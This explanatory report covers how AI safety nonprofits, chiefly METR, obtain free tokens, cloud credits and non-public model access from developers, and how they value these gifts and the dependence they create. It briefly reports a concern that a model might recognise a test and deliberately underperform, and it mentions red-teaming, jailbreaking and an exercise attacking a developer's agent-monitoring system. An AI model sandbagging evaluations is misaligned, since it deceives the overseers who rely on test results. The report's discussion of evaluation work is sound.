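# Free compute credits and model access from AI developers: how safety nonprofits get them, value them and limit their dependence on them

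## What AI developers give safety nonprofits, and why it creates dependence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day) let some nonprofits that study the risks of those models use them for free. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, also give away computing time. This in-kind support, meaning goods or services given instead of money, consists mostly of credits, model use and access to things that developers do not sell. Many recipients are evaluators, outside groups that test a developer's models or review its safety practices.

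METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, accepts free tokens from AI developers but not their money. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. However, it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, while developers continued to supply model access and large quantities of tokens. METR's income therefore doesn't reflect most of its ties to the companies it evaluates.

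Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Outside those contracts, it refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

### Tokens, APIs, credits and checkpoints

A language model processes text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than an English word. Most researchers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send a request to the developer's computers and receive the model's reply. The developer bills for the tokens in both the request and the reply at its list price, the published price for paying customers. Credits are a prepaid balance that covers these bills until the recipient spends it or it expires. The credits discussed here are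 free to the recipient.

Testing a model uses far more tokens than chatting with one. Much of the current work concerns agents, models that a surrounding program allows to act step by step: run a command, read the output, try something else. The model keeps no memory between requests, so in the simplest design the program sends the whole record of the task again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record and the task takes *n* steps, the model reads

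*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. Take 2,000 tokens a step and 50 steps, and a single attempt comes to 2.55 million tokens. Because the same model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, evaluators repeat each task. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would bring the total to almost 1.3 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, and developers often charge less for text that a model has just processed, but they show why doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the tokens that it takes. Models that reason at length before they answer add to the output as well. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gave the example of a model that produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies to a test question.

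A theft from METR gives some idea of how large these credits can be. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its API keys (the password that identifies an account) and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models (METR 2026). METR said it was slow to notice partly because it was used to running evaluations that consume many tokens, and partly because it was not paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural limit.

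Some research requires more than API access to released models. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training, and the public never sees many of them. Researchers need earlier checkpoints to find out when in training a model began to deceive its users, and they need access to unreleased models to warn of dangers before release.

### What money can and cannot buy

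Cloud credits pay for rented computers, including the specialised chips on which AI models run. A nonprofit can use them to host its test environments, train small models of its own, or run open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Several competing vendors sell much the same service. OODA Loop reported in the summer of 2026 that some startups had received offers of more than $3 million in credits for cloud computing and tokens from multiple companies, and that some founders had played the companies off against one another. The companies want future customers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* describes the offers as a way to lock startups in early. A safety nonprofit is a less promising customer and probably has less bargaining power, but if one vendor's credits run out, it can buy the same computing from another.

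Tokens for released models are also on sale, but each model comes from one developer, and cloud companies can resell some models only with the developer's agreement. How much a nonprofit depends on that developer varies with what it uses the tokens for. METR could switch its "engineering" use, writing and checking its own software, to a rival's model with some loss of quality or convenience. But a study of how Anthropic's model Claude behaves under pressure has to use Claude, so if Anthropic stopped providing free tokens, the researchers would have to pay its list price or drop the study.

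Non-public access has no list price. It covers unreleased models, reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and internal information. METR's security rules put keys for public models in one category, keys for unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards in a more sensitive one, and information about training processes, release dates or internal incidents in a stricter one still. Access to a public model still counts as ordinary if the developer agrees to retain no data, but it counts as sensitive if the model's safeguards are switched off.

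One reason an evaluator would want such access is to see reasoning that is otherwise hidden. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Barnes told 80,000 Hours she worried that a model with 20,000 tokens to think in might recognise a well-known test and deliberately underperform. An evaluator who sees only the answer may be unable to tell this from real inability, however many ordinary credits they have.

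This access also requires the recipient to manage confidential information. METR (2026) described a policy that sorts information, including details of non-public access and relations with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A small group without such rules, or without staff to apply them, may not be a plausible recipient.

### From the 2023 pilots to offices inside Anthropic

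Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI models. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she started ARC Evals alone within the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and that ARC Evals became METR when it separated from the center in December 2023.

METR began working with developers when it was still called ARC Evals. In March 2023 it reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude, to which OpenAI and Anthropic had given it early access. OpenAI let the team try several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, and the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), which might have revealed abilities that the tests missed. The companies also gave compute credits for research on evaluation methods. METR later called these exercises informal pilots and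 said that nobody should regard either model as audited.

The arrangement then became routine. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 19 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three, all from 2025, concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so METR could study them without asking anyone. The list contains no assessment of an American developer's model without that developer's involvement. However, "Partnership" covers very different degrees of cooperation, and METR might have been able to do some of those 19 pieces of work alone. METR says that it takes no compensation for this work, and that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so the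 support goes well beyond testing particular models before release.

Access also became deeper during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. In October, Anthropic took in embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working within the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and an evaluator's right to publish varies with its tier of access.

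### Why developers give

Anthropic publicly explains giving outsiders access as a matter of trust. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to have outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Developers also want more tests than they can easily produce themselves. When Anthropic began paying outside groups to build evaluations in July 2024, it said that demand for good ones exceeded supply, as *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reported.

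Reputation is part of why developers provide this support. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to embed evaluators to "mounting public and political pressure". Some findings are also directly useful to the developer. For example, an Anthropic employee initiated the exercise in which METR attacked the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Recruitment may be another motive, but it is harder to document. Infobae notes that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who already know a developer's models well are obvious candidates for its jobs. This motive is an inference, though, and no developer has given recruitment as a reason for its support.

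### When a gift creates dependence

Organisation theorists have studied this kind of relationship for decades. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the basic definition in 1962, which Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a university lecture, summarises. Actor A depends on actor B to the extent that A cares about goals that B controls and cannot easily reach those goals elsewhere. B's power over A is equal to A's dependence on B:

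*P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B)

Dependence can be mutual, so B's advantage over A is *D*(A on B) − *D*(B on A). Two parties that need each other badly may be evenly matched.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this thinking to whole organisations and founded resource dependence theory. They argue that an organisation's dependence on an outsider grows with the importance of the resource, the outsider's discretion over it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance combines magnitude, which is the resource's share of the organisation's total inputs, and criticality, which is how badly the organisation would function without it. Jaquette uses the example of electricity to show that importance alone does not create dependence, since every organisation needs power but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it.

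The table shows how the three conditions apply to an evaluator that receives each type of support. The ratings are judgements and will vary with the work a group does.

| Support | Importance | Giver's discretion | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | High for groups that train or host models, low for others | Full over the gift, slight over ordinary sales | Several vendors |
| Tokens for released models | High in volume; critical when the study concerns that model | Full over the gift, some over sales through terms of use | Paying list price; other models for general work |
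| Non-public access | Often small in volume; critical for tests before release and reviews of internal risk | Almost complete | None for sale |

The last row shows most clearly that a small contribution can be critical. A week with an unreleased model might use few tokens by METR's standards, but without it there would be no test before release. Tokens for released models are more like electricity, except that a developer is freer than a power company to refuse a customer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

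Developers have come to need evaluators too. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, so having none would be embarrassing. But Anthropic can choose among evaluators. It already works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others. Because METR has no substitute for Anthropic, the developer still has the advantage in Emerson's terms. This is why *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies.

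Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly satisfies the rule on shares, and it takes no money from Anthropic. It is much less clear whether METR is operationally independent, since its team works on Anthropic's hardware in Anthropic's offices, after years of receiving free tokens.

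METR has acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its early 2026 pilot, including the option for a company to withdraw without public notice. But dependence in this theory is the degree to which a giver can control the recipient, and a giver may not use that control. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR its desks five months later.

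## Obtaining credits and model access

A new group can start with the open application programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer small sums and accept researchers without contacts at the company. Research grants can provide more but take months. The largest allowances go to groups that have built a relationship with a developer.

### Open application programmes

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work on any publicly available OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university or other research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research, and must be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Nonprofits cannot use the credits for operational support. OpenAI checks that the applicant and institution are genuine and judges how well the proposal fits its research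 priorities. It reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait about four to six weeks for their credits, so a group that just misses the March review might receive nothing until July or August.

OpenAI does not extend or renew these grants, but a group that needs more credits can apply again and describe its progress. It also will not transfer credits to another institution, so a researcher who leaves a university to found a nonprofit has to submit a new application.

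Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offers a similar amount for a narrower range of subjects. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company gives $1,000 in API credits, and more in "rare special cases", for work it considers high priority in AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands a month and does not explain rejections or reply to unsuccessful applicants, so a group that hears nothing after the review should assume it was rejected. An organisation with several researchers should apply once, for a single account, and divide the credits among them.

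Neither amount has changed since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers in *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*. The comparison lists free credits for safety researchers only at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute found mentoring at Google DeepMind, and neither mentoring nor funding at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI.

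What $1,000 buys depends on the model and how a group uses it. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $10 per million tokens of input, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. For $1,000, a group gets 100 million tokens, enough for about 39 attempts at the 50-step task described earlier, not counting charges for the model's output. However, Anthropic charges only $0.25 per million tokens for text that the model has already processed and stored. A program that takes full advantage of this could make a few hundred attempts, enough for a pilot study. By comparison, the credits stolen from METR were worth about $600,000.

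Both developers are more generous to scientists. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, which began mostly with biology and now covers other fields. It also offers 10,000 subscriptions, free or discounted for a year, to scientists whose lead researcher works at an academic or nonprofit research institution. A safety nonprofit could apply if its work counts as science. But the rules for AI for Science allow Anthropic to use recipients' names and photographs in advertising anywhere in the world, forever, without paying or notifying them. An evaluator that wants to look independent of Anthropic might decide that the credits aren't worth accepting on those terms.

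OpenAI's largest offer is harder for an independent group to use. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026), the company plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 people at a limited number of universities. Researchers who qualify get the chat product, which is of little use for running thousands of automated tests.

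### Grants and cloud credits

Some research funders add credits to a cash grant. The largest example for safety work is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on their risks. In 2025 the project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI says it can also offer recipients cloud computing and API credits. When the project began, the UK government announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would provide up to £5 million in computing credits.

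UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a package of cash, computing credits and expert support that the institute puts together case by case. The institute considers how much the applicant asks for and why, the project's length, the type of organisation and the computing the work requires. A group that wants credits should estimate its token and computing use in the application, because the institute has little else to base the amount on.

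The process is slow by the standards of AI research. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives a deadline of 10 September 2025 for the first round, after which shortlisted applicants had to complete a full application. The government announced the first awards, to 60 projects across eight countries, on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. By then a group might have wanted to study a different model from the one it had proposed. The government planned a second round.

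AI companies pay for part of this fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth. UK AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences as backers. Recipients deal with a public body instead of a developer's staff. But a group that refuses all money from developers, as METR does, would have to decide whether its rule covers a pooled fund.

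The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2024. This public program gives US researchers computing time and other resources, some of which companies contribute.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run their own credit schemes for researchers. Their platforms rent out machines and can also offer uses of a model that the developer's research credits don't cover. For example, Anthropic has no fine-tuning service on its own API and refers researchers to Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, but they can't spend its research credits there. A group that wants to fine-tune Claude would therefore need AWS credits or cash. Before applying to any cloud scheme, a group should ask whether the credits pay for other companies' models on the platform or only for rented machines.

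### Negotiated access for established groups

Groups that test models on a large scale usually need a standing arrangement with the developer. METR gets its free tokens through such arrangements, which have no standard limit. Anthropic excludes unreleased models from its research credit programme and reserves them for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Its guidance for researchers does not explain how a group becomes a partner.

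Individuals sometimes get more access than their organisations could request through an application form. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The comparison doesn't mention an open call for applications.

METR seems to have first got early access to models partly because Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, already knew the people and the technical problem, and partly because the developers had few other evaluators to choose from. A group that starts now has more competition and may not include anyone who has worked for a developer. It can still build a record by testing open-weight models, or other public models at its own expense. Published results give a developer's safety team something to judge,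 but with so few known cases it is hard to say how much they matter compared with personal connections.

Mentoring programmes are an easier way to get to know people at the companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind supply many mentors to MATS, an independent programme that trains AI safety researchers, while OpenAI supplied one at the time of the institute's comparison. A trainee with an Anthropic mentor gains a collaborator inside the company, and Anthropic's rules give such collaborators a particular advantage in research on harmful behaviour.

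### When safety tests break the rules

Credits do not solve a problem peculiar to safety research, which is that the developer's automatic monitoring may be unable to distinguish a researcher's requests from a criminal's. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to. Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can involve thousands of such requests.

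The usual rules still apply under both open programmes. Anthropic's enforcement team acts when more than a set share of an organisation's prompts break Anthropic's usage policy, even if the organisation received research credits. OpenAI tells safety researchers who have been warned or suspended by mistake to appeal through its help centre. An appeal may restore an account, but a group with a publication deadline cannot rely on it succeeding in time.

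Anthropic grants exemptions, but not through the credit programme. A researcher who collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. Anthropic refers other researchers to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which supports and rewards jailbreaking research. The programme is better suited to finding holes in Anthropic's safeguards than to, for example, comparing how five developers' models respond to the same harmful requests.

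A group that gets an exemption should ask for it in writing, including the accounts, types of test and dates it covers. The enforcement team may not honor an informal message from one employee, particularly after that employee has left.

An exemption from the usage policy also may not stop a model from blocking requests. Developers use classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and replies for dangerous content, and these can interrupt a test even when the account is in good standing. Interruptions can delay the test and distort its results. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on standard benchmarks with its public safeguards on, the safeguards stopped it on some tasks. On most of the affected benchmarks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then completed the cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed the biology tasks. Anthropic says this probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores.

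An outside evaluator would face the same difficulty. If it tested the public version of Fable 5.1 on advanced biology, some of the answers might come from Opus 5. The test would reasonably estimate what an ordinary customer can get, but it would understate what someone could do with Fable 5.1 after defeating the safeguards. To measure that, the evaluator needs a version with fewer blocks.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

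Safeguards on models can obstruct customers' legitimate work, so developers have created trusted-access schemes. A customer proves who it is and what it does, and the developer relaxes some safeguards. These schemes control what a customer may do with a model but do not by themselves pay for its use.

Anthropic's main scheme for security work has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Under the October 2026 terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation submits one application with details of its identity, security work and security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and assigns the highest level the organisation qualifies for. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and need a paid plan. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation in depth.

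The programme suits companies that defend their own systems more than it suits groups that study AI. It covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so an evaluator that attacks its own test network would seem to qualify. But Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose main business is not defence, and a group that measures how well Claude can carry out attacks would have to explain why that counts as defence. If it did the work for a client, it might need separate approval. The usage policy still applies in full to approved users, so a group may need an exemption from the policy as well as admission to the programme.

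Approved users must also accept closer monitoring. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data to check for misuse, which may be awkward for an evaluator that wants to keep its test questions secret. From 15 December 2026, users with Defense Access must replace API keys with a more secure method of identification, and until then their keys expire every seven days. This precaution is understandable after the theft from METR, but a small group will have to spend time rebuilding the programs that run its tests. Access through a cloud company adds further conditions. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic limits the programme to organisations that meet special rules on data, so a group with AWS credits may be unable to use them for this work.

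OpenAI calls its equivalent Daybreak and divides it into two levels, Blue and Red. Blue users get fewer refusals from several general models when doing defensive work such as analysing malware. Red users can also do authorised penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and develop working attacks, and they get models specialised for cybersecurity. An individual can apply for Blue but needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red.

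Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, so a lone researcher cannot use the scheme to find out how capable Astra is at cyberattacks when it refuses less. An organisation can apply for Red, but OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees admission. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

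OpenAI's addendum for cyber access poses a financial risk to small nonprofits. If a customer's use of the access breaks the terms, the customer must cover the resulting costs that OpenAI owes to third parties, unless it is a government body that cannot lawfully agree to this. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply, so a nonprofit whose test escaped onto someone else's network could in principle owe more than it has. A nonprofit's board and insurer should read this clause before anyone signs.

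### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's biology scheme admits only organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show that their purpose matches their institution's mission and to describe their safeguards against misuse by insiders. They must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The approved uses include biosafety and biosecurity, which should help a group that studies whether AI could assist in making biological weapons. The group would still have to describe its tests in the application, because approval covers only the activities described there. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and requires the same kind of indemnity as in its cyber scheme.

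OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since 11 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that published prices would apply from 5 October. OpenAI's research credits probably do not cover the model, because they apply only to publicly available ones. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate programme that gives selected institutions with existing service agreements a less restricted version of the company's services.

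Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was less open when the company described it on 1 September. Members can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, but at that point only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The company said it planned to admit more life scientists and foreign partners.

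Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, open to applications until 2 August 2026, also offered free credits and possible exemptions for projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers. The terms of its programme for safety researchers include no such exemption, although these researchers are more likely than most to trigger those classifiers.

| Route | Amount | Speed | Strings attached |
|---|---|---|---|
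| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, for 12 months | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | Public models only; usage policies apply; no transfers |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Monthly review | Priority safety topics; public models only; no policy exemption |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No stated timetable | Scientific projects; Anthropic may use recipients' names in advertising |
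| UK Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, plus credits for some | Over five months from deadline to first awards | Research on misaligned AI; two-stage application |
| Cloud vendors' research credits | Set by each vendor | Varies | May exclude developers' models or trusted access |
| Negotiated access | No standard limit; may include unreleased models | Depends on the relationship | Individual contract; confidentiality |
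| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Fewer blocks; no credits | Target of seven business days | Defensive work; monitoring; security controls |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Fewer refusals; no credits | No stated timetable | Authorised security work; indemnity |
| OpenAI biology access | Fewer restrictions; no credits | No stated timetable | Organisations only; approved uses; indemnity |

### Who gets in

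The published rules show what developers prefer, but not who succeeds. Finding that out would require comparing applicants with recipients, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes figures for the two groups in its programme terms.

The developers' clearest preference is for certain topics. Anthropic funds the safety questions that it considers important, so a group whose research it thinks misguided has little chance of free credits. OpenAI accepts a wider range of topics. Its *Researcher Access Program application* lists fairness, misuse and economic effects alongside alignment, and invites proposals on other questions. Anthropic's maximum science grant is fifty times its usual safety grant of $1,000, which also suggests a preference. But the gap exaggerates the difference, because the $1,000 programme has to serve very many applicants and a few established safety groups receive far more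 through private arrangements.

An applicant's institution and location also affect access. OpenAI gives universities priority for its free ChatGPT accounts, and both companies give organisations deeper trusted access than individuals. Researchers in countries where a developer does not offer its API cannot get its research credits. But OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with limited financial and institutional resources, and it encourages early-stage researchers to apply, so it may help a new nonprofit to mention its lack of money in the application.

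Personal contacts matter most for the most sensitive access. Anthropic used to handle research credits by email. Its guidance, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, asked applicants for their LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles and links to their most relevant alignment work, and promised a reply within a few business days. Anthropic now uses a form and a monthly review, so it responds more slowly but treats applicants it doesn't know more consistently. It still relies on an employee to request exemptions from its usage policy.

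## Calculating what free tokens and access are worth

Free tokens come without a bill, so a group that receives them has to work out their value itself. It can use the price a customer would have paid, the developer's cost of providing them, or the amount the group would spend if it had to buy them. These amounts can differ severalfold for the same tokens.

### List price, serving cost and replacement cost

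The list-price value of free tokens is what a customer would have paid for the same requests, after any discounts open to everyone. Anyone with the token counts and the developer's price page can check this figure. A group should therefore use list price when it tells readers how much support it received or compares gifts from several developers, though accounting rules may require another measure in its financial statements.

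Prices change quickly, so the group should value tokens at the prices in force when it used them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. A group that switched from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 and used the same number of tokens would report a gift worth 73% less, even though it depended on Anthropic just as much.

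Credits also have a face value, which can exceed what the recipient gets from them. The Decoder reports that AI companies offer $500,000 in credits to startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. A startup that used only $50,000 of its credits before the rest expired would have received a tenth of their face value.

Serving cost is what the developer spends to process the tokens, mainly on chips and electricity. It shows how much the developer gives up, and so how easily it could keep giving. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, free tokens cost the developer little more than the electricity. If paying customers would have used the chips, the developer loses a sale and the cost is close to list price.

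Outsiders can only estimate serving cost. In *Our latest work*, the research nonprofit Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A gift of $1 million in tokens would be about 0.01% of that, but the total covers the whole company, so it can't be used to work out the cost of a token. Anthropic's batch discount gives a rough idea of that cost. The company charges half price for large sets of requests that can wait, so unless it sells them at a loss, it can process those tokens for half the standard price or less.

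Replacement cost is what the group would pay if the gift ended. It is the best of the three measures for judging dependence and deciding how much to hold in reserve. It is usually lower than list price because people economise when they have to pay.

A group could save money by running fewer attempts, choosing a cheaper model or using fewer test questions. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) had models try to prove or disprove 492 unsolved mathematical conjectures with a limit of $50 on each, so a full run could cost $24,600 per model. It also provides a random subset of 100 conjectures for cheaper testing, which reduces the maximum to $5,000 at the same limit. The share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so a group that lowered its limit from $200 to $20 might expect to lose about ten points. That may not matter much to a group that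 only wants to rank models, but it matters more to an evaluator that wants to know the most a model can do.

A group that pays for access might also find a cheaper way to buy it. For *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events, researchers ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions that cost roughly $220 a month each, and thought the API might have cost ten times as much. A group can also use results that someone else paid for. Epoch AI runs many tests itself but also publishes results from outside sources, and for these it favours tests that would be too expensive to run internally.

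### The cost of an evaluation

To find the list price of an evaluation, multiply the number of attempts by the cost of each one:

cost = tasks × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

As an illustration, suppose an evaluator gives Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 228 tasks and has it attempt each one six times. In each attempt the model reads 4 million tokens, at $4 per million, and writes 100,000, at $20 per million:

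228 × 6 × (4 × $4 + 0.1 × $20) = 1,368 × $18 = **$24,624**

Input accounts for $16 of the $18, and most of that input is text the model has already processed. The simple agent described earlier resends the whole record at every step, so if each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total input reaches 4 million tokens after about 63 steps. Only about 126,000 of those tokens are new.

Prompt caching, the discount on stored text, removes most of the cost of the repeated tokens. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it again. If all the repeated text came from the cache, an attempt would cost about $3.40 and the whole evaluation $4,658. Real programs may get less of their text from the cache. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, 68% of the agents' input came from the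 cache. At that rate, with the rest charged at the storage price, the evaluation would cost about $12,200.

Sending requests in batches would halve the price of both input and output. But an agent needs each reply before it can take its next step, so the discount mostly helps with tests made up of single questions.

If the agent took twice as many steps, it would read about four times as much, and the evaluation would cost $93,024 without caching, 3.8 times the original cost. With perfect caching it would cost about $11,500, 2.5 times the original cost with caching. Some developers also charge higher prices for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company doubles that model's input and cache prices for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, a length this agent would pass at its 137th step.

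Most evaluators want to compare several models, so the table shows what the token counts from the example would cost on four models at the prices Anthropic and OpenAI listed in late 2026.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost without caching | Cost if all repeated text is cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $12,312 | $2,859 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $24,624 | $4,658 |
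| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $49,248 | $8,256 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $61,560 | $14,294 |
| All four | | $147,744 | $30,067 |

Models use different numbers of tokens on the same task, so the model with the lowest price per token may not cost the least to use. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests how well agents build 3D objects and scenes, reports an average cost per task of $21.17 for Opus and $5.58 for Astra, although Anthropic's recent Opus models cost less per token than Astra. In *PersonaCUABench*, however, the cost of a task followed the price per token more closely than it followed the number of steps.

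The program that runs the model also affects the bill. Testing on the 300 website tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026) cost $386 for Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and $166 for GPT 6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. To estimate its costs, a group should therefore run a few tasks with each model and program, record the tokens used and scale up to the full set. It should also allow for retries and for any models that grade the answers, though grading tends to be cheap. Grading cost less than $4 per 300 tasks in the *WebArena-Pro* runs with coding agents.

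Many useful evaluations cost far less than the one in the example. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine sets of tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses later data from the same project, gives a median of roughly $800 in API fees to test one agent on eight sets of tasks. A small nonprofit could pay that itself, but it would struggle to pay for tests in which a model works on each problem for hours or days.

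### What FrontierMath Erdős cost

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of this more expensive kind in September. The test has 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so the intended maximum is 68 × $300 = $20,400 per model, or $102,000 for the five models that Epoch tested first.

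Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems within the limit, and it solved two. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, more than ten times the intended maximum for a standard run. One of the later solutions cost $363 and another $617, but most of the money was spent on failed attempts. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems without solving any.

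Even the cost of the standard run is uncertain. OpenAI had not yet published a price for Astra, so Epoch's program counted spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts stopped at the $300 limit had really used $545 to $572 of tokens. They recalculated the cost of every attempt and excluded from the score a solution that had cost $405. Epoch gives the cost of the standard run as roughly $20,000, but at Astra's own prices, 65 attempts at $545 to $572 plus the three that produced solutions would cost between $36,000 and $38,000. The $20,000 figure seems to count only the budget that Epoch intended to use.

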